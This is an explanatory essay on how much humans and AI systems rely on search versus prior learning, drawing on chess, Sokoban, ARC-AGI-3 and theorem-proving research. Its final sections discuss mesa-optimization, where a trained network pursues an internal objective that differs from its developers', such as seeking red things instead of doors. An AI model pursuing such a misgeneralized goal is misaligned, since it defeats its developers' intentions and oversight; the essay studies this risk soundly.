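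Dunbar's biologists used analogies to suggest hypotheses, design experiments, fix experiments that had gone wrong and explain things to each other. Only fixing an experiment is much like solving the radiation problem, and the scientists still had to try the fix. Both analogies from outside biology were used to explain things.

Bo Christensen and Christian Schunn found a similar pattern among engineering designers in 2007. The designers mostly used analogies from their own field to spot problems and analogies from other fields to explain ideas. When trying to solve a problem, they used both kinds. No reliable general figure exists for how often these analogies led to a solution that worked, partly because a count of analogies in meetings doesn't show what happened to each idea later.

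Whatever MAC/FAC carries over from the source is likewise a conjecture that something else has to test. For example, comparing the atom to the solar system suggests that electrons orbit the nucleus as planets orbit the sun. But according to early twentieth-century physics, an orbiting electron should give off energy and spiral into the nucleus almost at once. In 1913, Niels Bohr added a rule, with no counterpart in the solar system, that allowed electrons only certain orbits.

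## Can learning beforehand replace search at the moment of choice?

Recognition, abstractions, subgoals and analogies all draw on what a person learned earlier. A chess Master may consider only three moves, but she has practised for thousands of hours and studied the games of people who practised before her. Counting only the moves she examines during a game could therefore miss most of the search that led to her choice.

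Chess computers allow a clearer comparison, because their designers can vary how much a program learns in advance and how much it searches during play.

### Preparation and deliberation

In *Unified Theories of Cognition* (1990), Allen Newell distinguished two ways of deciding what to do. Preparation means using knowledge already in memory, and deliberation means searching for an answer at the moment of choice. Newell drew a chart with the amount of stored knowledge on one axis and the number of situations considered per decision on the other. Curves on the chart connect combinations that perform equally well, so a system that knows more can search less without performing worse.

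Andy Jones measured such curves in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), using programs that played Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. A program with ten times as much training could play equally well with about one fifteenth of the search. A program that needed 1,500 units of search per move would need about 100 after ten times the training and about 7 after a hundred times.

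*Précis of Unified theories of cognition* (Newell, 1992) presents a program called Soar as a single theory of many kinds of thinking, from quick reactions to language and problem solving. When Soar can't determine its next step, it sets a subgoal and searches for an answer. It then stores the result as a rule, so it can skip the search the next time the same situation comes up.

### A Master, AlphaZero and Deep Blue

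IBM's Deep Blue beat world champion Garry Kasparov 3.5–2.5 in 1997. Its builders, Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2002), reported in *Deep Blue* that the machine examined an average of 126 million positions a second in its longer searches during the match.

AlphaZero, a program from the company DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go through self-play* (Silver and colleagues, 2018) reports that it searched about 60,000 positions a second. The table compares both programs with the Masters in Gobet's think-aloud experiment.

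| Player | Positions per second | Positions in three minutes | Main preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Master | 0.08 | 14 | Thousands of hours of practice |
| AlphaZero | 60,000 | 10.8 million | 44 million games against itself |
| Deep Blue | 126 million | 22.7 billion | Rules for judging positions, opening and endgame databases |

The Master's figure counts only positions mentioned aloud, while the programs' figures count every position they examined. But this difference in counting can explain only a small part of the gap. Even if Kasparov examined 350 positions per move, Deep Blue examined about 65 million times as many and won by a single point.

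Deep Blue had a lot of preparation too. Its chips could measure about 8,000 features of a position, grandmasters helped build its opening book, and it had statistics from 700,000 earlier games. But its builders relied on search much more than a human player can.

AlphaZero shows how much a program can reduce its search by preparing better. In a 1,000-game match against Stockfish, it won 155 games and lost 6, although Stockfish examined about a thousand times as many positions per second. But AlphaZero still searched on every move, and it had also searched during training. For each move of its practice games, it ran 800 simulations, each following one line of play to a new position. If those games averaged 100 plies, training took about 3.5 trillion simulations, as many as AlphaZero would run in about 8,000 games of 40 moves at its match speed.

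### How much does a Master learn?

Fernand Gobet and Guillermo Campitelli asked 104 Argentinian chess players how much they had practised, for a study published in 2007. Those who became masters needed 11,053 hours on average. The fastest took 3,016 hours and the slowest 23,608, and some players practised for more than 25,000 hours without becoming masters. People can't recall years of practice exactly, but memory errors are unlikely to explain an eightfold difference. Psych Web's *Expertise and Domain Specific Knowledge* gives a figure of up to 50,000 hours, or about 17 years at eight hours every day, which it credits to Chase and Simon.

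Masters may also know more chunks than the 10,000 to 100,000 estimated earlier. Gobet and Simon later suggested as many as 300,000.

Memorised openings are easier to measure. Chassy and Gobet compared 76,562 games from 2008 with a catalogue of known opening moves in the chess program Fritz 12. They assumed that the player who first departed from the catalogue had known the moves up to that point. Players followed the catalogue for an average of 17 plies in games that lasted 79, so about a fifth of a typical game was already known.

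Chassy and Gobet converted this depth into a number of moves by assuming that a player prepares for three possible replies to each move and learns one answer to each reply. A player with the white pieces learns one first move, three replies, three answers to those replies, nine replies to the answers, and so on. The last column adds up these moves for both colours.

| Level | Rating | Average depth known (plies) | Estimated opening moves learned |
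|---|---|---|---|
| Class B | 1600 to 1799 | 14.3 | 10,930 |
| Class A | 1800 to 1999 | 15.6 | 32,800 |
| Candidate masters | 2000 to 2199 | 16.7 | 59,044 |
| Masters | 2200 to 2399 | 18.0 | 98,410 |

A small difference in depth requires a lot more learning. Masters know only about one ply more than candidate masters, but that ply adds more than 39,000 moves.

For the same reason, the estimate depends heavily on the assumed number of replies. With two replies instead of three, the Masters' total falls from 98,410 to 3,577. Chassy and Gobet consider the higher figure plausible because two strong masters could nearly always recognise positions from their own games, which contained about 30,000 plies per master. But recognising a position is easier than remembering which move to play there, so this is weak evidence for the higher figure.

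A chunk can appear in many positions, unlike an opening move, which is useful only in one exact position. Even so, much of what players know seems specific to the openings they play. Chassy and Gobet describe research by Bilalić and colleagues in which players remembered positions and solved problems much better when these came from their own openings. The advantage was worth about 200 rating points, so a grandmaster outside his specialty would play like a master.

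Learning beforehand replaces calculation better in some tasks than in others. In *Search Versus Knowledge in Human Problem Solving*, Bratko, Hristova and Guid (2016) separated noticing a promising idea in a tactical chess problem from calculating whether it works. Across a wide range of playing strength, calculating ability distinguished successful players better than knowledge of patterns did. This is evidence that strong players need to search, but their skill at searching may itself depend on what they have learned through practice.

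### Search that other people have already done

Chassy and Gobet call knowledge of chess openings "compiled search". Generations of players tried different moves, lost games and published their analysis, so a student can learn in an evening what took them decades to work out. The student examines very few alternatives because earlier players have already rejected most of them.

Maxime Derex and colleagues observed this on a small scale in *Causal understanding is not necessary for the improvement of culturally evolving technology* (2019). Participants adjusted four weights on a wheel to make it roll down a track as fast as possible. Each person had five attempts and passed their last two settings to the next person in a chain of five. The wheels got faster along the chain, but people's understanding of why did not improve. The fifth person's wheel could benefit from all 25 attempts in the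 chain, though she made only five of them.

We can include earlier search in the count by spreading it over all the decisions it helps with. If preparation involves P evaluations and serves N decisions, and each decision needs S more evaluations, the average is:

P/N + S

A player who examined 4.8 positions a minute, the average for Gobet's Masters, throughout 11,053 hours of practice would examine about 3.2 million positions. If she then played 2,000 serious games of 40 moves each, her practice would add 40 positions to each of her 80,000 decisions. Adding the 58 that Gobet's Masters mentioned brings the total to 98, which is still tiny compared with a computer's total.

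These figures are rough, since people often play through published games much faster than that. They also leave out the search done by everyone who contributed to her books. That search could be enormous, but thousands of other players also use its results, so each player's share may be small.

Opening theory largely moved search to an earlier time rather than eliminating it, because people found the good moves by comparing them with worse ones. But general knowledge may save far more search than it took to acquire, because someone who understands conservation of energy can solve problems that nobody has ever tried. Learning also needn't involve comparing candidates. The usual way to train a neural network is to adjust it repeatedly in the direction that reduces its errors, without building many networks and keeping the best one.

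### Strong chess from a single look at each move

Anian Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested how much of a chess engine's search a network could learn in advance. Their paper, *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* (2024), describes a network with 270 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. They took 10 million games from the website Lichess and had the engine Stockfish spend a twentieth of a second judging each legal move in the positions. This produced 15.3 billion training examples, which would take a single copy of Stockfish about 24 years.

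The network learned to predict Stockfish's estimate of the chance of winning after each move. During a game, it makes this prediction for every legal move and plays the one it rates highest, without working through the opponent's replies.

Ruoss and colleagues also held a tournament between programs, which gave them ratings on a common scale.

| Program | Search during play | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
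|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero's move-choosing network alone | None | 1620 | 61.0% |
| Ruoss and colleagues' network | Scores each legal move | 2299 | 93.5% |
| AlphaZero | 400 simulations per move | 2502 | 95.8% |
| Stockfish 16 | A twentieth of a second | 2706 | 99.1% |

Both AlphaZero rows have the same training, so the difference of almost 900 points comes from search and from the second network that judges positions during the search. Ruoss and colleagues' network made up most of that difference by learning from an engine that had already searched.

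On Lichess, the network reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people but only 2299 against other programs. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that people often resign lost positions, while programs play on and give the network more chances to make a mistake. Lichess ratings tend to be higher than official chess ratings, so 2895 doesn't mean the network plays as well as a world champion.

Some of its mistakes arose because its input was only the current position. It couldn't detect repetition, although a game can be drawn when the same position occurs three times. When several moves seemed almost certain to win, it sometimes switched between them without finishing the game. To deal with this, the researchers let Stockfish, a search program, choose the move when the five best moves all appeared to have more than a 99% chance of winning, so the complete system occasionally relied on search.

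Even without Stockfish, the network looks one ply ahead, like the Intuitive Gamer, and compares about 30 moves in a typical position. A typical Master considers about a tenth as many first moves.

Later researchers have mostly tried to combine learning with look-ahead. Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion*, trained a network to generate a short sequence of future positions and moves along with its next move. It played better than a network that predicted only the next move, even when that second network was given a tree search. Ye's network still examined future positions, but had learned to generate them itself.

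*Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (Schultz et al., 2025) describes language models trained to play several board games. Adding search made the models substantially stronger. In chess, they reached grandmaster level while searching far fewer positions than a conventional engine, closer to the number a person might examine. Training reduced the amount of search they needed, but some search still helped.

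### Do these networks look ahead internally?

A program can learn to consider future moves even if its code contains no search procedure. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner and colleagues (2024) looked for this ability in the network that proposes moves for Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess program, with its usual tree search switched off.

The network has a separate set of internal numbers, called activations, for each square of the board, so the researchers could test whether it used information about a square that would matter only later. They chose puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker network didn't, then changed each puzzle slightly so that the original solution no longer worked.

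Next, they ran Leela on the original puzzle but replaced the activations for one square with those from the changed puzzle. If the square matters to Leela's choice, this should make Leela less likely to play the right move. Replacing the activations for the square Leela would move to after the opponent's reply often had a large effect. Replacing those for most other squares had little effect.

The researchers also found parts of the network that carried information from the squares of later moves to those of earlier ones. Disabling one such connection worsened Leela's choice of move more than disabling others did. They also trained a simple program to predict Leela's following move from its activations. The program was right 92% of the time in positions where Leela rated one line clearly best.

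The first two tests are the most important, because a network can contain information that doesn't affect what it does. When the researchers changed Leela's activations, its choice of move changed, which showed that it was using information about a future move. However, they had selected positions that suited the test, so the result shows that Leela sometimes looks ahead, but not how often.

It also doesn't show that Leela compares several possible futures. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025), Diogo Cruz found that Leela could use information about moves up to seven ahead, and that it sometimes considered more than one line of play. How far it looked depended strongly on the position.

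Clearer evidence of how a network can build a plan comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a walled grid until each one is on a target. Boxes can't be pulled, so one bad push can make the puzzle impossible to solve. Researchers have studied a small network that learned the game by trial and error and can process the same position several times before it moves.

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), Taufeeque and colleagues found that the network solved more puzzles when given extra processing time at the start. It had also learned to walk in circles before difficult moves, which gave it more processing time.

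Bush and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, found activations that encoded which way the network planned to push each box. They could see a plan form before the network carried it out. When they changed the activations to encode a different route, the network often followed it, even if it was longer.

A second study by Taufeeque and colleagues, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), explains part of the mechanism. The network extends possible paths forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. When a path runs into an obstacle, a negative signal travels back along it and erases its last few steps, which lets another path take over. This closely resembles search with backtracking, although no one wrote a search procedure for the network.

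It is hard to say how many candidates the Sokoban network examines, because it extends many paths at once and those paths share steps. A person's brain might do something similar while she reports only one plan.

### When the problem is new

Stored knowledge should help less when a problem differs from those the solver has practised. Chess960 is a test of this because the pieces on the back row are shuffled into one of 960 starting positions, which makes memorised openings almost useless.

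In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros and colleagues (2025) trained a chess network the same size as Ruoss's. The network nearly always made legal moves in very unusual positions and adapted its strategy to some extent in Chess960. But it played worse than programs that searched, though this weakness was less noticeable against people. People also rely on preparation, so an unfamiliar starting position may hurt them too.

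ARC-AGI-3, a test released by the ARC Prize Foundation in March 2026, consists of small interactive games with no instructions. The player has to discover what the controls do and what the goal is, then complete a series of levels.

The score for a level starts with the number of actions people need when playing for the first time, divided by the number the program takes. This ratio is then squared and capped at 100%. If people need 10 actions and the program needs 20, it scores (10/20)<sup>2</sup> = 25%. If it needs 100, it scores 1%. A program that solves a game by trying everything therefore gets almost no credit.

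At first, the best AI systems scored below 1%, while people could solve every game. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in the ARC Prize Foundation's July 2026 results. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), the foundation reported two scores for Astra, each with a different harness. A harness is the software that passes the game to the model and manages what the model can remember.

| System | Harness | Score |
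|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Standard, the same for every company's models | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter, with memory features designed by OpenAI | 99.9% |

The Standard score is fairer for comparing models. The same model produced both scores, so the difference between them suggests that keeping track of what happened earlier in a game matters a lot.

These scores show that a system can learn an unfamiliar game in about as few actions as a person. They don't show that it considers as few possibilities, because the test counts only actions in the game, and a program could compare thousands of plans before each action without losing points. The scores also don't rule out relevant preparation, since playing hundreds of other games would give a system a good idea of what buttons, keys and doors tend to do.

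### Thousands of attempts at a proof

Mathematical programs can afford to try many candidates because a proof checker can reject wrong ones automatically. Researchers often report the percentage of problems a program solves in *k* attempts, counting a problem as solved if at least one attempt passes. If every attempt has an independent chance *p* of success, the chance of solving the problem is:

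1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>

A program with a 0.1% chance of success per attempt has about a 3% chance of succeeding at least once in 32 attempts and a 99.97% chance in 8,192. If better training raises the chance per attempt to 10%, the program has a 97% chance of succeeding within 32 attempts.

Two programs from 2025 show a similar tradeoff between preparation and search. Both used miniF2F, a collection of school and competition math problems written so that a proof checker can read them.

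| Program | Parameters | Attempts per problem | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 671 billion | 32 | 82.4% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 671 billion | 8,192 | 88.9% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | 32 billion | 32 | 88.1% |

Goedel-Prover-V2, the newer program, did almost as well with 32 attempts as DeepSeek-Prover-V2 did with 8,192. Its developers used different training methods, which let it generate better candidates despite its smaller size. But each attempt can contain a long chain of reasoning, including ideas that the program tries and drops, so 32 attempts may involve many more than 32 candidates in the sense used for chess players.

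Preparation and deliberation are hard to separate in AlphaProof, another DeepMind program, which Hubert and colleagues (2025) describe in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*. AlphaProof first trained on about 80 million formal problems. When given a very hard problem, it could generate millions of variants, practise on them and then return to the original.

At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems, including one that only five human contestants solved. It spent two to three days on each, while the contestants had four and a half hours for three problems. AlphaProof practiced on variants of each problem, which counts as learning, but it did so only after seeing the problem. A student does something similar on a smaller scale when she follows Pólya's advice to try an easier version first.

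Better-trained models can also reduce the number of samples needed for open-ended discovery. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov et al., 2025) describes a system that repeatedly prompts language models to improve a computer program and keeps the versions that score well. The paper says thousands of samples are enough, compared with millions for FunSearch, an earlier DeepMind system. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 complex matrices using 48 multiplications, one fewer than the best previous method.

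The number of candidates examined is harder to reduce when no automatic checker is available. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (2026), Feng and colleagues ran a DeepMind system on 700 questions by the mathematician Paul Erdős that a public database listed as open. The system produced 212 answers it rated promising. Mathematicians graded 200 of them and found 63 technically correct, but only 13 answered the question Erdős meant to ask.

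## Is general intelligence a search process?

In August 2022, Ivan Vendrov and John Wentworth disagreed about whether people search when they solve hard problems. Both thought that people compare few complete solutions and rely instead on abstractions, subproblems and analogies. Vendrov concluded that human reasoning is not much of a search, while Wentworth thought that efficient search works this way.

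### Two readings of the same facts

In the comments on *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search*, Vendrov described a search-like program as one that lists possible actions and evaluates their consequences. Wentworth objected that this is only one way to search, and a very inefficient one, which he called "brute force search". Gradient descent, the usual method of training neural networks, is more efficient because it calculates which direction will reduce the error, so judging candidates is a tiny part of its work. In his view, people rely even less on judging candidates.

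Vendrov agreed that gradient descent and A\* were typical search algorithms, but said that they evaluate millions of candidates on realistic problems. People directly evaluate perhaps a few dozen, so he considered their reasoning "not very search-like". He placed Gauss-Jordan elimination at the opposite extreme from search, because it solves simultaneous equations by removing one unknown at a time, without trying out candidate answers.

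Two days after Vendrov's essay appeared, Wentworth defended his own view in an essay that used the earlier example of the grocery trip. The shopper can settle the time first because he knows a dozen stores in different places, and one of them will probably be near wherever he is just before or after the trip. Frozen food has to go straight home, so he picks a time at the end of the day.

Suppose he could shop during any of 84 hours in the week. With 12 stores, he has 84 × 12 = 1,008 combinations. If only five of those hours are free, and only one comes just before he goes home, he can shop then, at the store on his way. He never compares two complete plans. This is barely a search in the narrow sense, but it is one in the broad sense, because he could use the same method to plan a dental appointment or a trip to the cinema.

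One commenter suggested calling this "general-purpose planning", since "search" makes people think of algorithms that try one option after another. Wentworth wanted to keep the connection with search algorithms, because many of them don't compare complete plans either. To get from Los Angeles to Seattle, A\* finds routes to places in between, such as Sacramento, and uses an estimate to decide which to extend.

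### Does the broad definition exclude anything?

Another commenter objected that Wentworth's definition seemed to include lookup tables, and perhaps every way of solving a problem. Wentworth answered that the definition excludes methods that work for only a small number of problems.

That rules out small tables but not large ones. A table of the best routes between 1,000 towns has 1,000 × 999 = 999,000 entries. It takes in any of 999,000 problems and returns a plan, so it seems to meet the definition. But adding one town requires 2,000 new entries, and closing one road could make thousands of old entries wrong, while a route-finding program only needs the new map.

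Wentworth calls the program retargetable, meaning that it can work towards a different goal when someone gives it one. The table can switch only to goals whose answers somebody has already worked out. People can handle goals that nobody prepared them for. Wentworth's example is a man named Benito, whose job over a couple of years included building a prototype of an office, finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice and shipping books abroad by Christmas. He did most of these things only once.

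A retargetable method can also solve its own subproblems. The procedure that finds a route to Seattle can find one to Sacramento. The General Problem Solver worked this way, applying means-ends analysis to each subgoal it set.

Matrix inversion is a harder case. Oliver Sourbut, commenting on Wentworth's essay, pointed out that it can be used to find the straight line that best fits a set of points. It works for almost any set of points, so it solves infinitely many problems, but it never tries a line and rejects it. Wentworth could reply that fitting lines is only one kind of problem, whereas A\* can handle any problem that can be described as a path through states. But he doesn't say how wide the class of problems has to be, so whether a method meets the broad definition is also a matter of degree.

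Sourbut would reserve the word "search" for processes that propose options and then judge them. He calls the judging step promoting. For example, someone fitting a line recognizes the kind of problem, remembers matrix inversion, thinks "yes, this will work" and does the calculation. She makes only one proposal, but this still counts as deliberation because she could have rejected it, for instance if the calculation had been too large.

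On this view, how many candidates someone examines matters less than what they do when their first idea fails, and experiments can test how people respond to that failure. Bilalić's chess players could evidently reject one idea and come up with another, because they did much better once the familiar winning sequence no longer worked. Many of Luchins's participants, however, failed when their practised method for measuring water stopped working.

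### A matter of degree

The narrow definition is easier to apply, but it oddly implies that the better someone knows where to look, the less her thinking counts as search. Vendrov accepted this. He wrote that an infinitely efficient search would never consider a bad action, and that he would call it optimal control. He also wouldn't call a program very search-like if it took five steps of gradient descent through a space of a billion numbers and then acted, because whatever set up its starting point would have done most of the work of finding the action.

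The same method can therefore be more or less search-like on different occasions. In the maze described earlier, A\* explores as few as six squares with a good estimate and up to 28 with an estimate of zero. Newcomers to a board game may compare dozens of moves, while Gobet's Masters considered about three. But strong players examine many more positions when the problem is hard, so no single count can show how search-like human intelligence is in general.

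Later in the discussion, Vendrov loosened his definition to cover anything that behaves roughly as if it were comparing solutions, especially in unfamiliar situations. He was unsure how to classify AlphaZero's move-choosing network, which learns to imitate the results of a search. He expected that the network itself didn't search, but thought it might make the same sorts of mistakes as a search program. Under a definition based on behaviour, the number of candidates a system examines is even weaker evidence of whether it is searching.

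### Selection and control

Vendrov based his narrow sense of search on what Abram Demski's 2019 essay *Selection vs Control* calls selection. A selection process can try an option, find out how good it is and then try another, and only the final choice matters. The simulated annealing algorithm, for example, repeatedly changes a candidate solution and checks the result. A control process gets only one attempt. A heat-seeking missile can correct its course as it flies, but it can't fly several paths and keep the best.

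Richard Ngo applied the distinction between selection and control to people in *On Goal-Models* (February 2026). He described a chief executive as mostly exercising control, because she tries to keep her company on a steady course. A school student who wants to run a large company one day is too far from that goal to steer towards it, so he first has to select a plan. A dancer selects a piece and then controls her movements as she performs it.

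A commenter disagreed about the student, because the student will have only one career and can't try out the others first. The commenter suggested that a dancer would be selecting if she learned half a dozen dances and let her coach choose among them.

Both descriptions of the student can be right. Demski notes that many powerful controllers contain a selection process. A chess program compares thousands of moves in its model of the game, but it can play only one of them on the board. The student likewise selects among imagined careers and then has to live with one. How well he chooses depends on how accurately he imagines them.

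Demski also observes that a search becomes more like control as each evaluation takes more time or computation. A process that can evaluate options instantly can check them all, but one that can't feasibly evaluate any has to get the answer right the first time. People examine only about ten states a minute, which may be why they put so much effort into deciding what to consider.

He was not sure that selection and control are two kinds of process. He thought they might be two ways of analysing the same process, and he was still somewhat confused about the distinction at the end of the essay.

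### How much can fifty candidates explain?

Demski's essay starts from a proposal by the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky to measure a process by how small a target it hits among all the possibilities. We can express this in bits, where each bit halves the possibilities left. If one plan in 2<sup>30</sup> (about a billion) would work, finding it takes 30 bits.

Comparing 50 random plans and keeping the best contributes log<sub>2</sub> 50, or about 5.6 bits. The other 24 or so must come from how the person thought of those plans. Comparing 500 plans would add only 3.3 bits. For a problem this hard, even the tenfold higher counts that Campitelli and Gobet found among strong masters would leave most of the bits to come from recognition, abstraction and the like. This is a good argument for Vendrov's view.

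The result changes if she can test parts of the plan separately, like the dials of Simon's defective safe. If the plan has six independent parts, each with one right option out of 32, there are still 32<sup>6</sup> = 2<sup>30</sup> possible plans. But she can find the right one, and so gain all 30 bits, in at most 6 × 32 = 192 trials of individual parts, though someone who counted only complete plans would still count one.

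Leon Lang raised this possibility in a comment on Wentworth's essay. He noted that a shopper may see a list of open stores without trying any of them, but the computer that produced the list had to go through a database. He thought some trial was necessary unless the answer was already stored. He also suggested that chess players sometimes do generate moves, evaluate them and look further into the best.

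Wentworth replied that trial and error quickly becomes hopeless as a problem gains dimensions (roughly, the independent choices it involves). It is fine once someone has reduced the problem to a few dimensions, but that reduction is most of the work. In the six-part example, though, the solver still finds each part of the answer by trial and error, so Wentworth's reply is compatible with a lot of narrow search at the lowest level.

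People may also evaluate options without being aware of it. Wentworth himself describes the shopper's reasoning as mostly subconscious, so a transcript would miss much of it. Similarly, a single analogy could result from a hundred thousand unconscious comparisons. But one could raise this objection against any count, however small, and it gives no reason by itself to think the comparisons happen. Eye movements and response times are better evidence, because they can reveal options that people don't mention.

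People can also draw on the results of earlier searches. *Clarifying mesa-optimization* considers a grandmaster with one second to choose a move. She probably relies on heuristics, many of which she learned through explicit search in games where she had more time. The essay concludes that her way of choosing was shaped by search but is not itself an optimizer.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) makes the same distinction using the example of a bottle cap. The cap's designer searched for a way to keep water in a bottle, but the cap doesn't search for anything. Similarly, a skill can come from earlier search even if not every use of it involves searching.

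### Dreyfus and Hofstadter

The disagreement is much older than the 2022 exchange. Newell and Simon's view is consistent with people examining few candidates, because they expected an intelligent solver to use what she knows to search as little as possible.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus rejected Newell and Simon's account in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a 1965 report for the RAND Corporation. He used one of their transcripts, in which a chess player notices that his opponent's rook is undefended and then works through ways to attack it. Dreyfus called the second step "counting out" and accepted that it resembled what a program does. But the player had first "zeroed in" on the rook, and nothing in the transcript suggested that he had gone through the other pieces to find it.

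Chunks may explain how a player could notice the rook so quickly, but Dreyfus was not satisfied with this kind of explanation. In *Mind over Machine* (1986), he and his brother Stuart argued that experts respond to a whole situation that resembles earlier ones, without breaking it into features or applying rules.

Julio Kaplan, an international master, played chess at about five seconds a move while adding up numbers that he heard about once a second. He more than held his own against a slightly weaker master. This suggests that strong players can choose good moves with little conscious calculation. But the test involved only one player, and five seconds leaves little time for search even without the sums.

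In 1996, Trevor Robbins and colleagues found that people chose worse chess moves while doing a second task that occupied their visual memory or general attention. The effect was about the same for strong and weak players, so experts seem to need to think too. The Dreyfus brothers accepted that experts deliberate when they have time and the stakes are high. Their stronger claim was that skill doesn't consist of such deliberation, and the evidence from fast chess partly supports this.

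The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter puts analogy at the centre instead. In a 2001 essay and in *Surfaces and Essences* (2013), written with Emmanuel Sander, he argued that people use analogy whenever they apply a concept. Recognising an unfamiliar object as a chair, for instance, means seeing that it is like other chairs.

Douglas Hofstadter and Melanie Mitchell developed Copycat, a program that solves letter puzzles such as "If *abc* changes to *abd*, what should *xyz* change to?" The obvious rule is to replace the last letter with the next one in the alphabet, but nothing comes after *z*. One neat answer is *wyz*. The alphabet starts at *a* and ends at *z*, so the solver can treat *xyz* as a mirror image of *abc* and replace *x* with the letter before it.

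Copycat sometimes finds this answer by exploring many possible groupings and matches at once and spending more computation on the promising ones, which is a search in the narrow sense. Hofstadter's theory is therefore compatible with search, and is mainly about which possibilities are worth comparing. The theory also shares a weakness with Newell's claim that all thinking involves a problem space, since it is hard to imagine an experiment that would show someone using a concept without analogy.

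### Why AI researchers care

Hubinger and colleagues treat whether a system searches as a safety question. They define an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective stored inside it. Training a neural network is a search for good settings of the network's parameters. If the resulting network also searches in this way, they call it a mesa-optimizer.

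Such a network could have a different objective from the one its developers used in training. In the paper's example, a program learns to reach the doors in mazes where every door is red. It may have learned to look for doors or for red things, since both would earn the same reward. If it had learned to look for red things, it would skilfully go to the wrong place in a maze with blue doors and other objects that are red.

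Hubinger and colleagues compare this to evolution, which selected people for having descendants. People search for ways to reach their own goals, and some decide not to have children.

They admit that their definition may not pick out the right systems. They assume that a system that searches will have a coherent objective, but say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for that. Demski also doubted that control processes should be left out, because a powerful controller could do serious harm without comparing any plans.

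The two senses of search raise different worries. Wentworth thinks an AI system's abilities could grow quickly if it acquired a general, retargetable search process. He also sees an opportunity, because researchers who found such a process inside a system might be able to give it a goal of their choice. Vendrov suspects, but says he isn't sure, that among equally capable systems, those that compare many options are more likely to fail catastrophically in new situations.

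### Would training produce search?

One reason to expect search inside trained networks is that a search procedure can be very compact. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a long maze. A list of every turn would take a lot of space and solve only that maze, whereas a short program that finds paths would solve any maze. If training favours compact solutions, it might produce the path-finding program even from a single maze.

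Wentworth explains why training might favor compact solutions. Suppose a network has ten parameters, each either on or off, giving 1,024 possible settings. A compact solution that needs particular values for only four parameters leaves six free, so 64 settings produce it. A solution that needs eight leaves two free, so only four settings produce it. If training were equally likely to end at any setting that worked, it would find the compact solution 16 times as often.

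Hubinger and colleagues also argue that search becomes more valuable as situations become more varied. Let P be the total effort that goes into training, in bits, and let N be the number of situations, each of which needs a completely different response. Training can produce a network able to do *x* bits of searching in each situation, at a cost of f(*x*), and spread the rest of the effort over preparing for particular situations. The total for each situation is:

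(P − f(*x*))/N + *x*

Suppose P is 1,000 and each bit of searching ability takes 100 bits of training, so that f(*x*) = 100*x*. The table compares putting everything into preparation (*x* = 0) with putting everything into search (*x* = 10).

| Number of situations | Bits per situation from preparation | Bits per situation from search |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 10 |
| 100 | 10 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 10 |

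This is a version of Newell's trade-off between preparation and deliberation. Hubinger and colleagues call it a toy model, and its least realistic assumption is that nothing learned for one situation helps in another. General knowledge does help, so preparation can be worth far more than it is in the table.

Vendrov objects to the compactness argument because a short program may take far too long to run. His extreme example is bogosort, which sorts a list by shuffling it until it happens to be in order. The program is very short, but sorting ten different items takes 3,628,800 shuffles on average. A neural network has fixed computing resources for each answer. Vendrov imagines one with at most 50 sequential steps, 100 million multiplications and additions per step, and 100 kilobytes of working memory. The resources it uses to compare options are not available for better heuristics.

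Hubinger and colleagues had similarly expected that a penalty on running time would make training less likely to produce search. Vendrov accepted that search might appear where there are few shortcuts to learn, as in mazes that change at random.

After reading Wentworth's essay, Vendrov said he had changed his mind substantially. He agreed that general ways of generating heuristics, such as relaxation, were a strong reason to expect something like A\* inside trained networks. But he thought only recurrent networks, which can run the same computation repeatedly, would benefit from applying one search procedure to its own subproblems. Transformers, the design behind most language models, instead pass their input through a fixed number of layers.

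Vendrov still rejected the compactness argument. He argued that training favours parameters with small values, which is different from favouring short descriptions. He added that if most parameters were free to vary, developers should be able to shrink a model like GPT-3 to a tenth or a hundredth of its size, but in practice performance dropped sharply after about a twofold reduction. Lucius Bushnaq replied that half of the parameters being free would already be a lot. Bushnaq also had some mathematics suggesting that small values and short descriptions might be nearly equivalent, and Vendrov said this would change his mind if it held up.

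In 2023, Meta's LLaMA-13B beat GPT-3 on most benchmarks with less than a tenth as many parameters. But Meta used different training data, and far more of it, so this doesn't show that anyone could have compressed GPT-3 itself that much.

### Recent evidence from language models

*The Depth Ceiling* (2026) tests how far ahead transformers can plan before producing any output, using simple problems in which a model has to find a path through a network of points. A small transformer that saw only complete solutions during training learned to plan up to three steps ahead, but failed abruptly at four. Larger language models did better when there were more branches, but hardly better when the paths were longer.

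The limit seems to come more from training than from the network's design. *The Depth Ceiling* notes that small transformers can learn to plan much further ahead if they are trained on short problems as well as long ones. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) describes a transformer that carries out depth-first search, which follows one path to its end before backing up to try another. With *k* layers, it can look 1 + 2<sup>*k* − 3</sup> steps ahead, so four layers give three steps and ten layers give 129. The paper proves that gradient descent can find this solution if the training examples include suitable intermediate steps.

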